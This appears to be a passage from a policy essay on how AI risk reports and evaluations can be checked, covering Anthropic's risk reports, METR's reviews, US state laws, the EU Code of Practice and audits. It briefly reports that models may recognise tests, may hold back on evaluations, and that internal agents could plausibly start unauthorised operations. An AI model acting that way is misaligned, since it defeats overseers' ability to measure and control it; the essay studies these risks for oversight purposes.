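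A one-page summary would have room for more results, such as Apex's score of 63.7% with extra software, more computing and the best of five answers to each question. It could also give the 95% confidence intervals, which are 58.9% to 68.5% for this score and 51.7% to 72.3% for the 15 experts. A reader would now conclude that Apex can match the experts.

According to the full protocol, the evaluators graded all five answers and kept the one with the highest score. Someone using Apex in a laboratory would have no grader and might pick a worse answer. Apex scored 52.6% with the extra software but without the additional computing or the choice of answers. A user might therefore get results between 52.6% and 63.7%.

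| Version | Who it suits | What they gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Customers and the general public | The main result in a few seconds | Any sign that a better set-up brings Apex level with the experts |
| One-page summary | Policymakers and journalists | Both scores, their uncertainty and the developer's conclusion | The means to check whether the developer chose the right figures and caveats |
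| Full protocol | Evaluators and specialist critics | The rule for choosing answers, and most of what they need to rerun the test | Hours of reading, and any details the developer has blacked out |

Once a developer has written the protocol, it can produce the other two versions with little extra work, though someone has to check that all three agree. For each figure, the summary should cite the page of the protocol that explains it. Policymakers who never open the protocol still benefit from it, because specialists can read it and warn them about problems such as how the evaluators chose the answers. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the method of choosing answers might count as a detail of elicitation and be restricted to trusted networks. But it would give an attacker almost no help, so the developer has no good safety reason to withhold it from the public.

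## Can readers check a risk assessment from its report?

Even with the full protocol of a biology test, readers can't tell how dangerous the model is. Some developers address that in a separate risk report, where they use evaluations and other evidence to argue how much risk a model or a company poses.

Anthropic publishes risk reports under the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic devotes more than 60 pages to alignment risk. It describes how this risk could cause a catastrophe, argues for eight numbered claims, lists the argument's limitations and gives an overall assessment. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Test results support only part of the argument, and the rest concerns safeguards, training methods, experience with earlier models and the company's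 judgement about how these fit together.

Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It offers four arguments, and says that two of them make such a misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but less so if they share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the same section of its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine more than one argument. Readers can raise this objection from the published text, but would struggle to judge how much less confident Anthropic should be.

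### From a low score to a low risk

Suppose a model scores 50% on the troubleshooting test with the 60% rule-out threshold, and its developer concludes that the model adds little to the risk of a biological attack. The argument has six steps, each with its own assumption. STREAM asks the developer to disclose something relevant to each of them:

| Step | What has to be true | What STREAM asks for |
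|---|---|---|
| The model knew the answers to about half the questions | The answer key and the grading are right | Who wrote the key, and whether anyone checked it |
| It can't do much better | The evaluator used good prompts and tools, and the model wasn't holding back | The model version, safeguards, prompts, tools and computing budget |
| It lacks expert-level laboratory skill | Anyone with that skill would score at least 60% | The threshold, the reason for it and when the developer chose it |
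| It can't help an attacker much | Attackers need that skill, and the model's other abilities don't make up for its absence | The kind of attacker, the route and the model ability in question |
| This will stay true while people use the model | Better tools or extra training won't close the gap | A forecast for the next three to six months |
| The overall risk is low | Other threats are small, or safeguards deal with them | The overall conclusion, its link to the evidence, what would have changed it, and notable disagreements |

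The last two rows are based on STREAM's interpretation category. That category also includes reporting how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, which helps readers judge how carefully anyone considered the other steps.

STREAM leaves two gaps near the end of the case for low risk. A developer can name one attacker and one route without arguing that these are the ones that matter, whereas Anthropic defends its choice of threats as a separate claim in its August report. McCaslin and colleagues also ask which safeguards were active during the test, but not how well they will work after release. This limit is reasonable because they wrote STREAM for evaluation results, but a report can meet the standard and still omit much of the case for low risk.

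Small doubts also add up. If a reader is 95% confident in each of the six assumptions, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six hold is only about 74%. The risk may still be low for reasons the developer never mentioned, so this doesn't imply a 26% chance of catastrophe. But a developer who claims the risk is very low needs either much stronger support for each assumption or other evidence.

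### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that models' ability to do AI research would be an early sign of what they could automate in other fields.

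Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so it had no low score to start from and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR examined the argument in detail in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private supplement with the survey questions, details of follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. METR also used information from a previous review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

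METR rated the reasoning and the information separately from its own agreement with each claim. These are its ratings for the central claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
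| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted the conclusion but thought that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. One of its main objections was that the lowest probability a respondent could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as if they had put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting staff enter any percentage. It wanted a larger survey for other reasons, but that wouldn't solve this problem.

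METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because software developers had misjudged it in METR's randomised trial. It noted that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for instance by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. It wanted an explicit argument that automation in AI research would come before dangerous automation in fields such as biology.

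A careful reader could have made the last two objections using only Anthropic's published argument. The system card for Opus 4.6 also disclosed that five of the 16 respondents had first chosen a different answer, and that Anthropic had then contacted them. Readers could reasonably worry that a follow-up from colleagues would push respondents towards the convenient answer. METR had the same worry, but Anthropic's summaries of the conversations gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

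METR learned of other problems only through private correspondence. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly given the lower answer. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

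The error was small and didn't affect METR's conclusion, but no amount of attention to the public report would have revealed it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Months of public use provide good evidence about a model, but a developer can't have that evidence when deciding whether to release it. When METR published its review in May, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report didn't cover.

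METR had fewer complaints about two earlier reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed that the risk was very low (METR, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, although METR wanted more analysis in places. A reviewer with the unredacted text can tell the public whether the hidden passages change the argument, which other readers can't check themselves.

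### A public report and its private version

By August, the question had changed from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript, describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said that month that it didn't believe its models had reached this point.

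METR read the private version of the August report along with a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

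*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultancy's blog post, quotes both the public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought a factor above two was plausible, though it considered the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

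If these quotations are accurate, the public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but concealed how close the decision was. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine a factor of 1.3. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing its central estimate and the range it considered plausible next to the threshold.

The correction also took a long time to reach the public. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that a report published in August covered events only up to 15 July. METR's review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that cutoff. A reader who waits for an outside review to learn how fast AI is improving may get the answer only when newer models have replaced the ones in the report.

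Some reviews draw on less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. A reviewer in this position can check whether the argument holds together and see what the public version leaves out, but can't verify that the internal report describes the underlying evidence accurately. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

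### METR's own risk reports

In a review, the outsider responds to claims the developer chose. METR has also written its own risk reports. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would start running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered whole companies instead of single models, and its timing didn't depend on any product release.

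Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose and received a draft of the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve the text.

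METR's main conclusion was that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but couldn't have made them highly robust. It organised its argument around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. Readers can follow that structure, but the process limited what they could learn in several ways.

The companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits removing some interesting supporting details without saying so in the report. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about which omissions matter.

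The terms also let any company withdraw without public notice before it approved the disclosure of its information. The report names four participants, but readers can't check whether a fifth withdrew. If companies with worse practices were more likely to withdraw, the report would make the industry look better than it is. METR doesn't say that anyone withdrew, and with so few leading developers, there may have been no such effect.

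METR also needs good relations with the companies to get access. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR says it still stands by its conclusions. Because of these unusually candid disclosures, readers know to treat the absence of criticism of a particular company as weak evidence in its favour.

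METR next studied one company in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They interviewed employees and received data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff on the project conclude that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

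Anthropic again had no say over the conclusions about risk, but it could redact any non-public information. This time it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table is an improvement on the pilot, when METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them important enough. But METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

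Some of the evidence is public. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which had criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey in February, warns that these interviews and polls are hard to interpret. A reader can see why, since the employees' estimate is six times METR's estimate for the company's overall progress. The two figures measure different things. A researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

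### Is published reasoning enough?

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal for questions this important. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks readers shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions, so evaluators should publish as much of the evidence as they can.

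She gives three reasons. Companies rarely share details with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents. Outside scientists could contribute more if they had the evidence, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator announces only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a thorough investigation from a superficial one, and a company could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

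Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. After METR's November report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

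His argument for keeping research methods private is strong, because describing a technique that made training much more efficient in a risk report would spread it to every competitor. The argument is much weaker for estimates and their uncertainty. A rival that learns Anthropic's research is going 1.97 times as fast as before hasn't learned how to match it. If Brinsa's account is right, Anthropic allowed METR to publish that figure in November, so there was probably no compelling safety reason to leave it out in August.

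Published reasoning is useful even when the evidence stays private. Readers of the February report could see that Anthropic had inferred "low risk" from "can't fully automate research" without considering partial automation, and they could object to this without internal data. But they couldn't find the miscounted answer or judge how much weight the survey deserved.

Whether the acceleration threshold has been met can depend on one withheld argument. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for that figure. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution and the contributions are additive, a doubling of progress means that AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI's contribution to meet the threshold,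 compared with 2 if AI accounted for the whole speed-up. METR considers totals of up to about 3 plausible.

Readers who do this calculation can see that the answer is uncertain, but they can't tell whether 80% is a good estimate. People who have read much the same material interpret it differently. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who reads METR's report and Anthropic's policy to mean that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to fit that evidence together.

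## Do the laws require sound evaluations or only disclosure?

METR could examine Anthropic's internal evidence only because Anthropic agreed to share it. A law can require developers to share evidence and set a minimum quality for their tests. The laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to disclose what they did and forbid them to mislead. The European Union also requires rigorous evaluations, but most of the evidence goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

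### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have fuller duties and must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

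A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date and supported languages. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in its system card.

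SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be. It doesn't mention the number of questions, human baselines, uncertainty or elicitation, so a report with one paragraph per risk could probably comply and still score close to zero on STREAM. The law encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but expressly doesn't require them. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

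Some information goes only to the state. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

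The law does more to make reports truthful than to make evaluations sound. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

This ban wouldn't cover OpenAI's mistaken HealthBench scores, because answers to ordinary health questions have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It might well cover the hypothetical developer described earlier that published only the lowest score from ten variants, since that report was accurate but misleading.

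The developer with the faulty answer key is a harder case. It believed its report, but a court might decide that it was unreasonable to rule out a dangerous capability using a key that nobody had rechecked. The ban can therefore apply to some careless evaluations, but only if they lead to a false or misleading statement. A developer that ran the same test and disclosed its weaknesses would probably not have violated the ban.

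Someone also has to discover the problem. SB 53 doesn't give any official a routine power to test models or inspect evaluation logs. The Attorney General could seek evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, which would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, so someone who had seen the nine unpublished scores could come forward.

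SB 53 comes closest to requiring sound evaluations by penalising large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will check every answer key, skipping the check is a violation. But developers write their own frameworks, and a vague promise is hard to break. A prosecutor would have as much trouble with Anthropic's second biology threshold as thezvi did. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics could at least see it weaken a commitment.

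Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. Some of the gaps exist because the principles cover things SB 53 was never meant to do. But the analysis raises a valid question about whether a law based on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks.

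### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53. It sets the same size thresholds, requires the same contents in transparency reports, and bans misleading statements with the same exception. Confidential summaries of internal risks go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety protocols, with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that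 the final law has neither the audit nor protection for whistleblowers, so New York has fewer ways than California to detect the false statements that both states ban.

New York has one advantage, which is that its new office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably make developers publish their baselines and elicitation details without a new law. Using the same power to set a minimum quality for the tests would be harder, because the Act mentions only additional reporting and publication.

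### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, broadly follows the other two laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that large developers must publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. Software could then detect a missing summary or a changed figure, but it couldn't check whether the original figure was correct. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says that summaries of risks from internal use go to the state's emergency management agency.

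The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual independent audit, while California and New York do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they have published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The public gets a "high-level summary" within 30 days after the developer receives the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

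Law firms disagree about what the auditor has to check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, together with an assessment of the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), partly quoting the law, describes an audit of compliance only with the section on frontier AI frameworks. If the narrower description is right, the auditor might not have to compare the transparency report with the underlying results, and the audit would then be much weaker evidence that the report is true.

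On either description, this is a compliance audit, which doesn't normally involve rerunning the developer's tests. Suppose the developer with the faulty answer key had promised in its framework to run a troubleshooting test with a 60% threshold. The auditor would find that the developer ran the test and applied the threshold, and could truthfully report full compliance. If the framework also required someone to recheck the key after every change, the auditor would probably notice that nobody had. As in California, the result depends on how much the developer promised.

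Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outside organisations and auditors that assess AI systems. Rules about assessors can make their findings more trustworthy, but what those findings certify still depends on what the assessors are required to check.

### The European Union's rules on the evaluation itself

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models and those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

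The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) spells out what this means in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the EU's AI Office that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but, according to the chapter, isn't conclusive evidence of it.

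Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a model report for the AI Office. The report contains a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the safety margins used, and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. It also includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and describes how the company ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baselines. These requirements resemble STREAM's but cover more of the case for low risk, including how the safeguards work and how the company decided to proceed.

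The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, whereas STREAM lets the developer choose its example. In the invented test with 300 faulty answers among 1,000, five random questions would include at least one with a faulty answer about 83% of the time. To recognize the fault, the AI Office would still need someone who knew the biology and would have to see how the software had marked each answer. But it can ask for more samples and for detailed documentation of the evaluation.

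The report goes to the AI Office without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can remove sensitive commercial information. The public could therefore get less detail under the Code than a developer following STREAM would publish voluntarily.

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests themselves. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had pointed out that no standards existed for the quality of such evaluations, and had proposed internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability as goals for the EU. The appendix requires the first three:

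| What the evaluation must have | Ways a company may show it |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Large enough samples, statistical tests, keeping test data out of training, repeated runs under different conditions, close inspection of the model's outputs |
| External validity | Documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | Successful reproduction by outsiders, peer review, or giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation |

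Appendix 3 also requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could manage. Evaluators need enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They also need enough engineering support to find and fix bugs that would make a model look weaker than it is, such as the faulty answer key. A developer that never looked for that bug would struggle to argue that it had followed Appendix 3.

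The appendix has weaknesses, however. It doesn't name construct validity, although the Code does require methods that are appropriate for the model and the risk. Some of the evidence it accepts is only disclosure. A company may show external validity by documenting how its test differs from real use, but listing the differences doesn't make the results hold outside the test. The company and the AI Office could also reasonably disagree about whether the elicitation was state of the art.

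The Code gives outsiders more opportunity to test a company's claims than the American laws do. Qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company, must test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so under Article 92 of the Act, for example when the documents it has received aren't enough to judge compliance.

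If the AI Office uses these powers well, it could certify much more than a reader of public reports can. But outsiders won't learn much from seeing a model on sale in the EU, because the Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the company's report before release. The company files the report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office agrees.

### Penalties for false statements and poor evaluations

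In California, a large developer that makes a banned false statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same amounts for Illinois. In each state, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. California and New York also ban false statements by frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but their penalty clauses mention only large developers.

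None of the three states has a separate penalty for a poor evaluation. To be penalized, a developer must have misled the public, broken its own framework or failed to publish something required.

EU law does penalise poor evaluation itself. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, which include state-of-the-art evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, while a million-dollar fine would be about 0.005% of turnover.

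These maximums are weak evidence of how regulators will act. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, New York's law isn't yet in force, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Proving that a published figure is false is also much easier than proving that a test fell short of the state of the art, so even in the EU the early cases may be about missing or misleading information.

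| Law | Complete | True | Sound | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Sets no minimum quality, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | Requires only that decisions follow the developer's own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Requires the same summaries, and a state office may add to them | Has the same ban, with higher penalties for repeat violations | Same as California | Same as California |
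| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Requires similar summaries in machine-readable form | Gives an auditor unredacted material, though the auditor may not have to check the transparency report | Has an auditor check compliance, with no requirement to rerun the tests | Has an auditor check whether the developer followed its framework |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Requires a detailed report to the AI Office, but often only a summary for the public | Lets the Commission demand documents, test the model and fine companies for misleading answers | Requires state-of-the-art evaluation, with validity and reproducibility under the Code | Requires a detailed justification under the Code, which the AI Office can challenge |

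## What can independent evaluators and auditors certify?

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so most outside checks on American developers still depend on agreements between a developer and the people who examine it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, criticising the usual alternative, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers also see uses for outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) mentions confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and supplementing the developer's expertise.

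An outsider who only confirms a claim can show that a report is true. In the invented case of the faulty answer key, someone could watch the developer run its test and honestly confirm the score of 55%. To discover that the key was wrong, the outsider would need to know some biology and be free to examine things the developer hadn't asked them to check.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practice

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association to which SecureBio belongs, has a standard called AEF-1 for the terms on which evaluators work. SecureBio, which helped to write it, has published an account of how it meets each of the standard's five headings:

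| AEF-1 heading | What SecureBio undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Test versions close to the one the developer will release, ask for versions without safeguards, and state publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclose any funding, and accept none that depends on the results |
| Analytic autonomy | Choose its own methods, and control the analysis and wording of its public reports |
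| Transparent methods and results | Publish which tests it ran, the settings and model versions, and how long it had access |
| Sensitive information | Withhold dangerous or proprietary details, never let a developer redact results to hide bad ones, and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions |

If SecureBio keeps these promises, its reports deserve more trust than a developer's report on itself, because SecureBio has less reason to slant the results and the developer can't remove an embarrassing score. Readers still have to take SecureBio's word that it complies. The rules on access also help make the evaluations sound. But the rules under the five headings, as SecureBio describes them, set no minimum quality for questions or grading, so an evaluator with a faulty answer key could satisfy them all.

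SecureBio's additional practices deal more directly with the tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on tasks it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have trained on them. But the comparison needs many private tasks. With 50 private tasks, 150 shared tasks and a model that gets about 65% right, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 15 points, so a 10-point boost from training on the shared tasks could easily go unnoticed.

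SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't target particular tasks, and withholds the solutions to its private tests. This protects the tests from gaming, but it also prevents developers from pointing out wrong answers in the key. OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by studying the individual problems that its model kept failing.

### Grading how far an auditor can be trusted

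Auditing usually goes further than testing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information, such as training records and staff interviews, to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. An audit like this could help show whether a conclusion about risk is supported, which a test of one model can't do alone.

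Because some audits dig deeper than others, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more access to non-public information, so they can rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
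- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** would leave auditors with still fewer assumptions to take on trust. At the top level, they could rule out deception large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

On this account, no audit available today can rule out the possibility that a determined company has deceived its auditor. Auditors can ask for more records, which makes deception harder, but even a good audit gives only fairly strong grounds for believing a report.

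The levels measure how confident readers can be in an audit's findings, whatever those findings are. An AAL-2 audit might conclude that a company's biology tests are poor, so a company that advertised "AAL-2" as a safety rating would be misusing it. How well an audit judges the soundness of the tests depends on what the auditors do with their access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria instead of validating the company's choices, and to protect construct validity. These are recommendations, and the level alone wouldn't show how well the auditors had followed them.

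Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions stops holding. *Audit Cards* recommends that auditors provide something similar, but a lapse is more useful to readers than a caveat because someone has to act when a finding lapses.

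### Tests that developers never see

An evaluator can prevent contamination by keeping the test material from developers. In July 2026, NIST launched AITE, a voluntary programme that tests AI models on unseen data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring, so two models' results should be comparable. The first three tasks concern image analysis, according to NIST's announcement, so the programme can't yet be used to check claims about weapons or cyberattacks.

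A score from a programme like this is good evidence for one part of a report, because the developer couldn't have trained on the questions, chosen the metric or kept quiet about a misconfigured run. Readers still need to know how many models the developer submitted, because secret questions don't stop a developer from entering ten variants and advertising the best.

Secrecy also makes some flaws harder to find, as it did with the errors in FrontierMath. Outsiders could not check NIST's data for mistakes. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that researchers and domain experts can contribute datasets and tasks. Specialists may well write better tasks than NIST's staff, but the data stays secret only if the contributors are careful too. A reasonable compromise would be to pay a few independent experts to check a random sample of the answers and publish the error rate.

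### How trusted hardware can prove a test result

Sequestered testing requires a developer to trust the tester with its model, or the tester to trust the developer with its questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a method that requires neither. It uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The method works like this:

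1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
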